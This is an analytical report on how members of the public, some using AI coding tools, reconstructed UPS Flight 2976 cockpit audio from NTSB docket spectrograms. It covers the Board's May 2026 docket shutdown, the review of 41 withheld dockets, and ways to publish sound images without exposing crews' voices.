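McElhone said that "the AI is just using tools that already exist." He thought someone could write the code by hand but would need much longer. The work includes finding the chart within the page, reading its axes, converting colors into magnitudes and connecting the result to existing software for estimating phase. An experienced audio engineer could have done all this before AI coding tools existed, but McElhone could not have done it in ten minutes without one.

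The Board's explanation, "advances in image recognition and computational methods," is therefore partly right. The mathematics was old, but far more people could now apply it with little effort. For an agency deciding what to publish, this matters more than the age of the algorithm. The risk no longer depends on a specialist taking an interest in a particular docket, because anyone with a coding tool who reads a post about one can now try to reconstruct the audio.

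It is less clear whether AI also shaped the sound in the posted clips. On Hacker News, one anonymous commenter cited a news article in which the creator of a reconstruction said he had used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The commenter guessed that the image alone would not have had enough resolution. Another argued that AI had only saved some work on data preparation and coding, and had not recreated the pilots' voices. McElhone's account supports the second view for his own version. Others could have used different methods, and a program that cleans up speech can alter it without the user noticing.

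### Approximation, manipulation, fabrication or release

In its notice, the NTSB called the results "approximations" of cockpit audio, which is the most accurate term in use. The sound comes from measurements of the real recording, but the phases are estimates and the magnitudes lost detail in the conversion to and from an image.

Homendy called the posts "manipulated." The word is defensible in a narrow sense, because someone had to process the image heavily to get sound from it. But most readers would take it to mean that somebody had changed what the pilots said, and Homendy offered no evidence of that. In the same post, she complained that people could use technology to "extract" CVR audio from the Board's data. Audio extracted that way would be at least partly genuine, which is also why the privacy concern was serious.

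The strongest claim appeared in the headline of Godlewski's article in the magazine FLYING, *NTSB: UPS Cockpit Voice Recordings Fabricated With AI*. A photo caption added that people had used AI to "animate the crash transcripts." That would mean having a program read the published words in an artificial voice, and the result would contain nothing from the cockpit microphone. The article correctly describes people reconstructing approximate audio from sound spectrum imagery. Claburn mentions a separate recreation of the accident that used the transcript and a flight simulator, which didn't require a spectrogram.

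Critics, by contrast, equated the image with the recording. When the Board repeated on X that it does not release cockpit recordings, one user answered, "sounds like you do, just in a weird file format." A Hacker News commenter called a spectrogram "literally the same audio" and said that turning it back was trivial, then conceded that the phase was missing and the image had low resolution. Those concessions are large because a new file format can preserve every sample of a recording, whereas a spectrogram image discards information that software can only estimate. The critics are right about the practical effect, because the Board had published enough of the sound for strangers to hear the pilots speak. It is legally unsettled whether this counted as releasing a recording under section 1114.

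### What a listener can trust

Timing is the most dependable part of a faithful reconstruction. Each column of a spectrogram represents a known moment, so the order of sounds and the gaps between them should be accurate to within a few hundredths of a second. The reconstruction should also preserve the broad rise and fall of loudness, and the pitch of any clear tone or alarm within the spectrogram's frequency range.

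Individual words are less certain. Vowels show up well in a spectrogram because their patterns are strong and change fairly slowly, but many consonants depend on short bursts of faint, high-frequency noise that an image can easily lose. A listener who has read the Board's transcript knows which words to expect and will tend to hear them even in poor audio, so a match between the clip and the transcript is weaker evidence of clarity than it seems.

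If the clip and the transcript differ, the transcript deserves more trust. The Board's group worked from the original recording and could use whichever microphone channel was clearest for each sound. Its members typically include people who know the crew's voices. A word heard only in a reconstruction could be real, since the Board removes some remarks before publication, but it could also be noise that resembles speech.

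Tone of voice is only partly recoverable. Manley's impression that the pilots sounded calm is plausible as far as it rests on their pitch and pace, which a good spectrogram preserves. A slight tremor or a strained, breathy quality is harder to recover, and phase errors can hide it or add roughness that wasn't in the original. The clip is poor evidence for any finer judgment about what the pilots felt.

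The same caution applies to background sounds. An echo or a metallic edge may come from the phase estimates, so it isn't reliable evidence of what was happening to the aircraft. Silence is also ambiguous, because a sound may have been too faint for the color scale or outside the chart's range. For the unidentified ringing, the original recording and the Board's spectrograms are better evidence than audio computed from the spectrograms, because that audio cannot contain any new measurements.

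A listener also has to trust whoever posted the clip. They can partly check it by making a spectrogram of the clip and comparing it with the Board's image. If someone had inserted a sentence or replaced a voice, the two images should differ visibly at that point. But this check can't confirm that the phases are right, because many slightly different sounds would produce nearly the same image. A direct comparison would require the original cockpit recording, and the Board has not published any assessment of how closely the clips match it.

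## How access was shut off and restored

The UPS docket had been open for a little over two days when the NTSB closed its entire docket system. The Board reopened most of the system the next day, 22 May 2026, but kept the dockets for 42 investigations closed, including the UPS one. By 30 May the UPS docket was available again and the 41 others were still under review.

### The sequence of events

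The times in the table are in Washington time, four hours behind UTC. The count of 42 comes from *NTSB Restores Public Docket as It Reviews AI Recreated Cockpit Audio*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News. NTSB spokesman Peter Knudson gave NPR the count of 41.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 May, 8 a.m. | The UPS hearing begins and the Board opens the docket |
| 20 May | Scott Manley posts his warning on X, and the hearing ends |
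| 20 or 21 May | Members of the public post the first reconstructions |
| 21 May, 3:07 p.m. | The Board announces that the docket system is unavailable |
| 22 May | The Board restores general access but keeps 42 investigations closed, including UPS 2976 |
| By 30 May | The UPS docket is open again, and 41 dockets remain under review |

The NTSB (2026) said in an advisory a week before the hearing that it would open the docket at the start of the session. Homendy confirmed in her opening remarks that the docket had opened that morning. The spectrograms were therefore on the website for about 55 hours before the Board announced the shutdown.

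Particle News dates the reconstructions to 21 and 22 May. People may well have posted more clips on the second day, but the first clips must have appeared before the Board's announcement, which mentioned the reconstructions. Claburn reports that people "promptly" turned the image into audio after Manley's post, so the first clips probably appeared within a day.

The main outage had already begun when the Board posted its announcement. Neither its start time nor the hour when access returned on 22 May is publicly known. Counting from the announcement, the outage lasted between nine and 33 hours, or about 18 to 26 hours if staff reopened the system during ordinary office hours. Claburn's article, published at 8:20 that evening, quoted Homendy as saying that the docket was offline, but she had made the remark earlier, so it does not show that the system was still down.

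These figures apply to most dockets. The UPS docket was closed for longer, though no more than about nine days, and the other 41 were closed for at least as long.

### Why the count fell from 42 to 41

The simplest explanation is that the UPS docket was one of the 42 and its reopening left 41, but neither the Board nor any news organization is known to have confirmed this. The Board could also have reached the same total by reopening several dockets and closing others as staff found more images. The two numbers are not equally reliable, because one came from Knudson, who spoke for the Board, and the other came from an aggregator that relies on other outlets' reporting.

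If the simple explanation is right, the Board reopened none of the other 41 dockets in the first week. That would not be surprising, because staff first had to check whether those dockets had a problem. For the UPS docket, they already knew which document had caused the problem, and the audio was already public.

### How the Board explained the closure

The NTSB said in its notice that it had taken the system offline to examine "the scope of the issue" and evaluate solutions. It hoped to restore access as soon as possible but did not set a date. WDRB (2026), a Louisville television station, reported that the agency had not said when full access would return.

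The spokesperson who told CNN that nobody had known audio could be recreated from a picture also said that the Board had been publishing this kind of material for years. Staff were checking that nothing else in "the docket" could compromise anyone's privacy, according to Skores. It is unclear whether the spokesperson meant the UPS docket or the whole system. Searching the whole system for every possible privacy problem would mean reading thousands of files. The Board reopened most dockets within about a day, so its first check must have been much narrower.

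In its 21 May notice, the Board wrote that advances in image recognition and computation "have enabled" people to reconstruct cockpit audio. At the end of the month, Knudson told NPR that artificial intelligence "may allow" it. Knudson's wording is more tentative about something the Board had already acknowledged, and it gives AI a larger role.

Knudson also said the Board had "longstanding procedures" to protect cockpit recordings and other sensitive material. Those procedures covered the audio but not images of it, so they could not have prevented this release.

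The Board did not describe publishing the images as its own mistake in any of these statements. One person replying to the announcement on X thought it should have, and proposed wording in which the agency admitted that it had "screwed up." NPR said the agency "inadvertently allowed" the reconstruction, which seems fair, because the Board published the images deliberately but does not appear to have understood what people could do with them.

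### The requests to X and Reddit

In a post on X quoted by Claburn, Homendy called it "deeply troubling" that technology could extract cockpit audio from "visualized data we share to help the public understand" an accident. She said the docket was offline for now and the Board was urging "X, Reddit, and others" to take the posts down.

The Board could only ask the platforms to remove the material. Copyright, the usual legal tool for removal, would have been of little use because Board staff had made the spectrograms, and US law gives no copyright to works that federal employees create as part of their jobs. Removal therefore depended on the platforms' own rules and their willingness to help.

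X does not seem to have acted quickly, since Claburn found reconstructions still available there about a day after the Board's announcement. Neither X nor Reddit is known to have said publicly whether it would comply. NPR repeated Homendy's request on 30 May without mentioning any removals. Moderators may still have taken down individual posts without announcing it.

The Board's own announcement also drew attention to the clips. The NTSB (2026) post on X had about 162,000 views after about three hours and about 334,000 after 14 hours. Some of those readers probably learned from it that the audio existed. This would have been hard to avoid, because closing a public records system without giving a reason invites speculation, and Manley's followers would have guessed the reason anyway.

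### What the closure cut off

The shutdown notice covered only the docket system, which the NTSB's *Open Government* page describes as holding "all public electronic documents pertaining to accident investigations." The page also lists several other sources, including a database of civil aviation accidents since 1962, the Board's safety recommendations, and datasets on the government website Data.gov. Someone researching an accident could presumably still look up the basic facts and any recommendations, but not the interviews, photographs and test results behind them. CNN's report that the Board had paused the release of "nearly all information" about its investigations was therefore somewhat overstated.

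Most of the closed files had nothing to do with cockpit audio. Pipeline accidents don't involve a cockpit, and few cars or trucks carry a voice recorder. Most aviation accidents involve small private planes, which generally don't have one either. Some trains and ships do carry voice recorders, so a few railroad and marine dockets could have contained similar images.

The Board may also open dockets for safety studies and special investigation reports, according to the docket rule reproduced by CustomsMobile. Any such dockets in the system would also have gone offline.

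The interruption was a minor nuisance for many readers, such as someone studying an old derailment who could come back after the weekend. It was more serious for people with deadlines, such as a lawyer preparing to question a witness or a reporter still reviewing evidence from the UPS hearing. A FOIA request was not a practical substitute because agencies ordinarily have 20 working days to respond. The notice did not mention any other way to get a file urgently.

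The timing of the shutdown was particularly awkward for the people affected by the Louisville crash, because the docket was going to be their main source of new information until the final report. The Board took it offline on 21 May, the day after Homendy addressed survivors and bereaved families in closing remarks published by the NTSB. "Our proceedings are public so that you can see" how the Board investigates and who does the work, she told them. She also warned that the Board might not speak publicly for a while.

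The hearing record was also unfinished. The Board had promised to add the transcript and admitted exhibits to the public docket. Parties and witnesses were due to receive the transcript electronically by 27 May and could send corrections until 19 June without using the public website. Anyone outside the party system, including other airlines that still flew the MD-11, depended on the website to see the record.

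Closing the UPS docket also removed the cockpit transcript from public view, two days after the Board had published it as the law required. Section 1114(c) sets a deadline for releasing a transcript but does not specify how long it must remain online, so a temporary removal probably did not violate that section. The docket rule is a bigger problem for the Board because it has no exception for emergencies. A court might well accept a short interruption while an agency deals with an urgent legal problem. But the longer a docket stays closed, the more the Board would need a specific legal reason to withhold each document, and the weaker its case for withholding the rest of the docket along with one suspect image.

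### Whether the Board needed to close everything

Journalist Matthew Keys criticized the shutdown in a reply to the announcement. "Pulling a repository of public records is unprecedented," he wrote, calling the move inappropriate "regardless of the reason." NPR also described the Board's response as unprecedented, while CNN called it rare. Neither mentioned an earlier case of the Board deliberately closing the whole system, and none is publicly known.

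Keys is probably right that the shutdown was new, but it could still be justified. If an agency discovered that its website was exposing victims' medical records, few people would want the records to stay online while staff worked out how many there were. The shutdown is better judged by whether the danger on 21 May justified closing thousands of mostly harmless dockets.

The best argument for the Board is that it did not know which dockets were exposed. It had been publishing images of cockpit sound for decades, and if nobody at the agency had realized that speech could be recovered from them, it would have had no reason to keep a list. It also had little time to make one, because a reconstruction could take only minutes. Anyone who had read about the UPS case could have searched the system for another sound spectrum study and put a second crew's voices online before staff found the file.

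The Board's announcement would have increased this danger if the other dockets had stayed open. It referred to images released in "NTSB investigations, including" the UPS case, so readers could tell that images had been released in other cases too. The wording does not rule out that people had already reconstructed audio from other accidents.

The Board had at least three narrower options:

- It could have removed the sound study from the UPS docket, or closed that docket alone. This would have been quick, but it would have left every other spectrogram online.
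- It could have closed only some kinds of transport. The NTSB search page already sorts dockets by mode of transport. Pipeline files, and probably most highway files, could have stayed open at very little risk.
- It could have searched for the exhibits most likely to contain spectrograms and closed only those dockets. A search for "sound spectrum" in document titles would have found studies like the one in the Atlas Air docket, but it would have missed an image inside a longer report with a different title.

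By 22 May, the Board was keeping the dockets for 42 investigations closed while all others were open, so the system did allow selective closure. It is less certain that staff could have done this on the afternoon of 21 May, because they would first have needed a list of the dockets to close. Turning off the whole system was probably also faster than closing a large group of dockets, and it carried less risk of missing one.

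NPR put the number of affected investigations in the thousands. Even if that meant only 2,000, the 42 that the Board kept closed after its first check were about 2 percent of the total. The Board had temporarily shut the other 98 percent for a problem they apparently did not have. It learned the number only by checking, though a critic could cite it as evidence of overreach. The figure is better evidence of how long a first sort took, which was roughly a day at most.

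On balance, a short closure of the aviation dockets was reasonable. Closing the pipeline and highway files was harder to justify, although it did little harm because most of them were soon restored. The Board would have had a much weaker case for keeping the whole system offline for weeks.

Another reply on X called taking everything offline "peak reactive," complaining that the Board had published charts of the sound and then acted surprised when people recovered audio from them. This is a criticism of what the Board did before 21 May. Checking the sound study before the hearing would have avoided the episode. At least half a day passed between Manley's public warning and the announcement, and removing one PDF during that time might have limited the number of copies. It is not publicly known when anyone at the Board first saw Manley's warning.

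### What the closure could still protect

The closure came too late for the UPS crew and their families. One person replying to the Board wrote that "people will just keep posting it," and Claburn did find clips on X the next day. Removing the PDF from the website stopped new downloads there, but people who already had it could still share it or use it to make a clearer version of the audio.

The closure could do more to protect the crews of other flights. As far as is publicly known, the voices in most of those dockets had not been reconstructed, and the crews' families had not been warned that this was possible. Taking the images offline made them much harder to find, although many had been public for years and anyone could have saved them. Someone who had just heard about the UPS clips would have needed to find a person with an old copy, whereas on 20 May they could have found the images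 by searching the Board's website.

Some people who replied to the Board sympathized with this aim. One wrote that they always favored transparency but did not think hearing someone's last moments would help people understand a crash better. Manley simply thanked the Board for looking into the matter. In a comment below Ryan's article *NTSB Temporarily Pulls Public Docket System*, a reader of the aviation site AVweb also applauded the shutdown, but seemed to think it was aimed at people who make misleading crash videos. These few self-selected comments do not measure public opinion.

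Another user feared that the Board would react to the complaints by keeping all its investigations secret, but most of the dockets were open again a day later. The worry is more reasonable for the dockets that stayed closed, because an agency is under little pressure to finish reviewing old files once public attention has moved on.

### Reopenings after May

Investigators added more documents to the reopened UPS docket on 1 July. The docket search page was working that month and again covered every mode of transport.

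Journalists were also using other aviation dockets by August. *NTSB Docket on the Philadelphia Medevac Crash Shows the FAA Never Inspected the Operator*, published by Aero Corner, draws on the Philadelphia Inquirer's reading of the docket for a medical flight that crashed in Philadelphia in 2025. The docket showed that the responsible FAA office had no record of ever inspecting the operator unannounced. The Board had not yet determined the cause of the crash, so it was still letting the public read evidence from unfinished investigations.

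As of early December 2026, the Board is not known to have named the other 41 dockets or announced the end of its review, and Knudson's count from the end of May is the latest public figure. The Board may have reopened some or all of the dockets without saying so. Readers can look up a particular accident on the search page, but if its docket is missing, the Board may never have opened one. They can tell that a missing docket was withdrawn only if they know it was public before 21 May.

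## The file review and what dockets publish since

The NTSB has not published a list of the withheld dockets or the criteria staff used to choose them. Public information about the review comes from the shutdown notice and short statements to CNN and NPR, all made in May 2026.

### What staff were looking for, and who decided

The NTSB described the search in two ways. In the shutdown notice, it mentioned only sound spectrum imagery. The spokesperson Skores quoted described a wider search for anything else that could compromise someone's privacy, which might include photographs or interview notes. Knudson's later statement to NPR again focused on the reconstruction of cockpit audio from "certain sound-spectrum imagery." The dockets that stayed closed therefore probably contained such imagery, but the Board has not confirmed this.

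The word "certain" suggests that staff considered some images safe. The number of withheld dockets fits that reading, since sound studies were routine and 41 seems low if staff withheld every docket with a spectrogram. But there may have been few such studies, because most accidents involve small planes without a cockpit recorder. The count alone is not enough to determine whether staff judged each spectrogram by how much speech it held or withheld every docket that contained one.

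The Flight 587 and Atlas Air studies are obvious candidates for the list, though the Board has not said whether it withheld either. On 28 July, the NTSB search page had no notice about withheld files, only a feedback link for people who could not find a docket.

The Board also has not named the officials who ran the review. Under the NTSB handbook, the directors of the Office of Research and Engineering and the Office of Aviation Safety can approve exceptions to the usual practice for cockpit recordings, consulting the general counsel where appropriate. They also decide how much of a recording staff will document and whether to produce a transcript or only a summary, so they are the obvious people to judge an aviation exhibit. However, the handbook covers aviation investigations, and closing a website that also held railroad and marine files may have needed a decision from Homendy or the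 full Board.

Knudson said that the Board had "evaluated additional safeguards," but did not describe any or say that the Board had adopted one. These could be anything from a second reader for sound studies to software that scans documents for spectrograms. In January 2026, four months before the hearing, NTSB engineer Chris Babcock told reporters at the Board's headquarters that it gave "a really high level of protection to the actual audio." A useful safeguard would extend some of that protection to images made from the audio.

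### The UPS docket after it reopened

Knudson told NPR that the UPS docket was available again but did not say whether it still included the sound study. No news organization is known to have compared the exhibits before and after the closure. Staff probably removed the study or replaced its images, because leaving it unchanged would have made little sense while 41 other dockets stayed closed, apparently over the same problem.

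The transcript very probably remains in the docket, because the law required the Board to release it and nobody at the Board suggested that it was part of the problem.

It is harder to guess whether the docket still includes the findings on the ringing. The passage that Hacker News users copied from the study gives the frequency and start time in words, which nobody can turn into the pilots' voices. If staff removed only the images, readers can still see what the Board measured, but withdrawing the whole PDF would have removed those harmless measurements too.

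Anyone can read the current list of exhibits in docket DCA26MA024, but finding out what changed would require a list or set of files saved before the shutdown on 21 May. A missing exhibit number would suggest a removal, and a lower page count under the same title would suggest a redaction. The total number of exhibits is a poor guide because the NTSB kept the hearing record open for additions and investigators posted more documents on 1 July, so the docket could have grown even if the sound study was removed.

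The NTSB's main web page about the accident, *UPS Flight 2976 Crash During Takeoff* (2026), does not help with the comparison. On 1 August it still showed the date of its January update and did not mention the review.

Copies of docket files held by other people could help show what the Board changed. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent research site that indexes more than 63,000 reports, offers docket files, figures extracted from them and a history of updates. A site like this could also keep a withdrawn image in circulation, although it is not clear that this one ever held the UPS sound study.

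### What the Board has released since May

The Philadelphia medical flight docket, which journalists were reading by August, is the best-known file from the months after the shutdown. It has no spectrogram because there was no cockpit recording of the crash, not because of the May episode. Avi-Go's *NTSB Releases Docket on Fatal Philadelphia Learjet Air Ambulance Crash* reports that investigators recovered the CVR but found that it was not working at the time of the crash and probably had not worked for several years. The docket contains several hundred pages of other evidence. Aero Corner reports that investigators had neither black box to work with, and that radar data show the jet rolling right and then sharply left within 10 seconds of its last radio call.

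A cargo plane accident in Miami shows more clearly how the Board now describes cockpit sound. On 6 September 2026, a Boeing 767 operating as 21 Air Flight 7598 ran off a runway at Miami International Airport. Three days later, the NTSB (2026) issued an update based on both recorders. The cockpit voice recorder held more than two hours of good-quality audio on four channels.

The update has a table of 22 entries, each timed to the second, covering about the last six minutes of the recording. Staff paraphrased everything the pilots said. In one entry, a pilot called for a flap setting and the other warned that they were going too fast. The only words in quotation marks are automated callouts from the aircraft's warning systems. Staff described other noises by what they resembled, such as sounds "similar to the aircraft touching down." A separate table gives flight data, including a groundspeed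 of 158 knots when the nose and right main wheels touched the runway. The Board said it would convene a group to write a transcript.

This format fully protects the pilots' voices because a table of paraphrases contains no sound, but readers have to rely on the staff's judgment. According to one entry, the comments about speed did not get "a consistent verbal response," and nobody outside the investigation can evaluate that description until they see the transcript.

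The Miami table is not evidence of a new policy. The 2019 handbook already provided for summaries, which it defines as overviews that may include the timing of selected sounds and a few direct quotes. Board member Todd Inman described the UPS recording to reporters in a similar way in November 2025, six months before the shutdown. An update issued three days after an accident also comes too early for a sound spectrum study, so staff had no spectrum images to leave out.

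In November, the Board recovered the CVR from a Learjet that had crashed in Florida on the first of the month, killing all nine people aboard. Aero Crew News' *NTSB Recovers Cockpit Voice Recorder from Fatal Florida Learjet Crash* (2026) reports that the Board sent the device to its Washington laboratory for evaluation.

A new docket with a sound spectrum study from a working recorder would be a real test of the Board's practice. The Miami investigation may not need such a study, because the flight data recorder logged more than 400 measurements. The Florida crash investigation is more likely to need one if that Learjet, like the one in the 2008 South Carolina crash, had no flight data recorder.

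### Policy changes and predictions

As of early December 2026, the NTSB is not known to have announced a written policy on spectrograms, though it may have changed its practice without an announcement. The handbook is internal guidance with no regulatory force, and the Board's Vehicle Recorder Division is responsible for updating it, so adding a paragraph on sound images would not require public comment or a vote in Congress. The handbook's foreword also says that staff will sometimes need to depart from its guidance, so the Board could handle exhibits case by case without writing a policy.

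News reports on the episode do not mention a bill in Congress or a change by a foreign investigator. Most of those reports date from May and June, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the year. A short amendment in a long aviation bill could also go unreported.

Investigators in other countries can also expose a crew's voices by publishing a detailed spectrogram. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for accident investigations, governments are supposed to keep the audio content of cockpit recordings from the public. The Board also helps with investigations that other countries lead, and its handbook has a chapter on that work and an agreement with the BEA, the French investigation bureau. A limit that applied only to the Board's own dockets would not cover a foreign report that used images from the Board's laboratory.

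Warren Randolph, the Board's chief data officer, is the most senior official to speak about dockets since then. He is also acting director of aviation safety, one of the two posts with authority over cockpit recordings. At an industry event in November, he said he was "committed to making sure that we're getting our data out there," according to AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026). He wanted dockets published promptly so that operators could use them in their own safety programs. He also argued that information companies share with the government needs more legal protection, because they will not share it if they expect punishment.

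Under the internal AI rules Randolph described, staff must declare when they have used AI, and they remain responsible for the result. The Board uses closed models to keep sensitive information out of the public domain. It is also using a language model specialized in aviation to help with transcriptions, and its scientists validate the text. These rules don't address the problem in May, which was what people outside the agency could do with a published image.

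The FAA's *25 hour cockpit voice recorder cvr requirement new aircraft production* (2026), a final rule issued before the episode, will increase the amount of speech at stake. The rule, dated 2 February, concerns recorders that keep 25 hours of sound on newly built aircraft. The UPS recorder held about two. A longer recording could let investigators check whether an odd noise had also occurred on earlier flights. That would give them reason to make more spectrograms, some containing the voices of crews who were not in the accident.

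Predictions about the Board's practice are easier to find than announcements. MiGFlug's blog article *Spectrogram Leak Cracks Open the Black Box* (2 June 2026) predicted fewer raw spectrograms, more processing and redaction, and "a harder line on what counts as 'audio.'" This is plausible, but the article doesn't cite anyone at the Board for it, and none of the later releases described above confirms it.

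### Ways to publish a picture of sound

The Board can show evidence like the ringing in several ways without revealing the crew's voices. The table compares them using the 30-second example recording from the discussion of spectrograms, where a full image had 3,000 columns and 257 rows. The figures are calculated for that example and do not describe the UPS file.

| What the Board publishes | Number of values | What a reader could recover |
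|---|---|---|
| All frequencies, 10-millisecond columns | 771,000 | Most of the speech |
| 6,000 to 6,700 hertz only, 10-millisecond columns | 69,000 | The ringing, and the timing of some hissing consonants |
| All frequencies, 250-millisecond columns | 30,840 | Steady tones, and when and how loudly people spoke |
| 6,000 to 6,700 hertz only, 250-millisecond columns | 2,760 | The ringing and its slower changes |
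| Frequency and strength of the ringing, every 250 milliseconds | 240 | The ringing alone |

The number of values is only a rough measure of risk. The narrow strip in the second row has more than twice as many values as the coarse image in the third, but it reveals less about the speech because it leaves out the frequencies that carry most of it.

The Board could publish the written findings and keep every spectrogram private. Nobody could then reconstruct audio from the images, and staff would not have to judge each one. But readers would have to accept the analyst's description of the sound. The Board would also need a legal ground for refusing FOIA requests for the images, and it is unsettled whether the ban on releasing cockpit recordings provides one.

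**Cropping to the band of interest** works well when the sound is far from the main range of speech. The ringing was at about 6,350 hertz, so a strip from 6,000 to 6,700 hertz, or 23 of the 257 rows, would show it with room on either side. Vowels have little energy at these frequencies. The hiss of an "s" does appear there, so a reader could tell when some consonants occurred, but that is far too little to recover a sentence.

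The unidentified tone at about 2,100 hertz is more difficult because it falls in the middle of the speech range. People can often follow simple sentences through a narrow band around 2,000 hertz, so a wide crop could leave understandable speech in the picture. A strip only 100 hertz wide would contain about three rows, showing the tone and some of the conversation's rhythm but very little to distinguish one vowel from another.

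Cropping also removes clues about where a sound came from. Many machines and alarms produce overtones at multiples of a basic frequency, and the pattern can help an engineer identify the source. In the UPS case, 6,350 hertz is about three times 2,117 hertz, which is close to the Board's approximate figure for the other tone. This may well be a coincidence, but an outside engineer would want to know whether the two tones started and changed together. The engineer could check this with two narrow strips on the same time axis, but would have no reason to if given only a strip around the ringing.

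**Coarsening the time resolution.** The Board could keep all the frequencies and blur the timing instead. If each column covers 250 milliseconds, 30 seconds of sound takes up 120 columns:

$$\frac{30\ \text{seconds}}{0.25\ \text{seconds per column}}=120\ \text{columns}$$

People speak roughly four or five syllables a second, so each column averages about one syllable and merges its consonants with its vowel. A steady tone looks almost the same from one column to the next, so the averaging preserves it.

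Some personal information would also remain. A reader could see when someone spoke and how loudly, and might be able to estimate the pitch of the voice. A drawn-out vowel could still be recognizable. Coarse columns across the speech range are not enough to protect the crew's emotions as well as their words.

Coarsening the images would make some kinds of study impossible. A click that lasts 5 milliseconds fills only 2 percent of a 250-millisecond column, so the sound of a switch like the one in the Atlas Air case would probably disappear. The Flight 587 analysts were looking for vibrations of up to 12 hertz, which an image can show only if it has at least 24 columns a second, each no longer than about 42 milliseconds. An image that fine could carry recognizable speech again if it included the speech range. To show the vibration without the speech, the Board could publish only the changing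 loudness of the high-frequency hiss the analysts used.

Staff would also have to limit how closely the columns are spaced, as well as the length of the windows. If an analyst used 250-millisecond windows but started a new one every 10 milliseconds, the picture would look smeared, but at full resolution it would have about 3,000 columns and 2,001 rows. That is six million magnitudes for a recording of 480,000 samples, and the windows would overlap heavily. Phase-estimation software depends on that overlap, which staff could remove by starting each window only when the last one ends.

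The Board could publish only the ringing's measured frequency and strength. A table listing both every quarter of a second would have 240 numbers, and an engineer could compare the frequencies with the known pitch of an alarm or a damaged bearing. The Board could also use the table to generate a clean tone, with no voices, for mechanics who know the aircraft by ear but don't read spectrograms.

Even a table of the strongest frequencies every 10 milliseconds could reveal the words. A listener can sometimes make out a sentence from three moving tones that follow the main resonances of a voice, an effect known as sine-wave speech. The Board would have to limit the table to the sound under investigation.

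A table's main weakness is that it includes only what the analyst thought mattered. Readers can check the comparison with a suspected source, but they cannot find a second tone that the analyst overlooked or mistook for background noise.

The best compromise for the ringing is probably to publish the coarse strip with a table of precise frequencies. The Board could print them beside a detailed spectrogram from its tests on the other MD-11. The ban covers recordings from accidents and incidents, so it does not appear to cover a test recording, provided staff remove any private conversation. Outsiders could then compare a detailed view of the test sound with an outline of the accident sound.

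Before releasing any image, staff could also try to turn it back into speech. The listener should not have read the transcript. With this test, staff would have caught the problem with the UPS images in an afternoon. A failed attempt would show only that current software could not recover the speech, so the Board would need to allow for better tools in the future.

### What outside experts would lose

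By the end of May, the Board still had not identified the ringing. A mechanic or engineer outside the investigation might recognize the pattern, but only if the Board publishes enough of it.

The Board could let independent acoustics experts examine a full spectrogram under a nondisclosure agreement like the one members of the transcription group sign. The experts could check the Board's analysis, but if they disagreed with it, they could not show readers the evidence. An expert who depends on the Board for access may also be slower to criticize it.

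Scott Manley, the only pilot NPR quoted on the images, understands why the Board keeps a flight's final moments private, even though the reconstruction improved his opinion of this crew. A reconstruction might have the opposite effect on another pilot's family. Neither the crew nor their relatives had any say in whether strangers would hear the voices.

MiGFlug warns that pilots may stop admitting confusion or mistakes aloud if they expect strangers to hear them, but gives no example of a crew doing so because of the UPS case. Pilots already know that the Board may publish a transcript, so any added deterrent would have to come from people hearing their voices. That could matter a good deal to some pilots, but nobody has measured the effect.

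The dispute over how much detail to publish concerns very few documents. In the 41 dockets still under review at the end of May, the Board could replace the sound images with a note and reopen everything else. The handbook already includes a placeholder for CVR reports in the docket management system, so staff are used to marking where a sensitive document would go. If the note named the missing exhibit and gave the reason, readers could also ask for a safer version.
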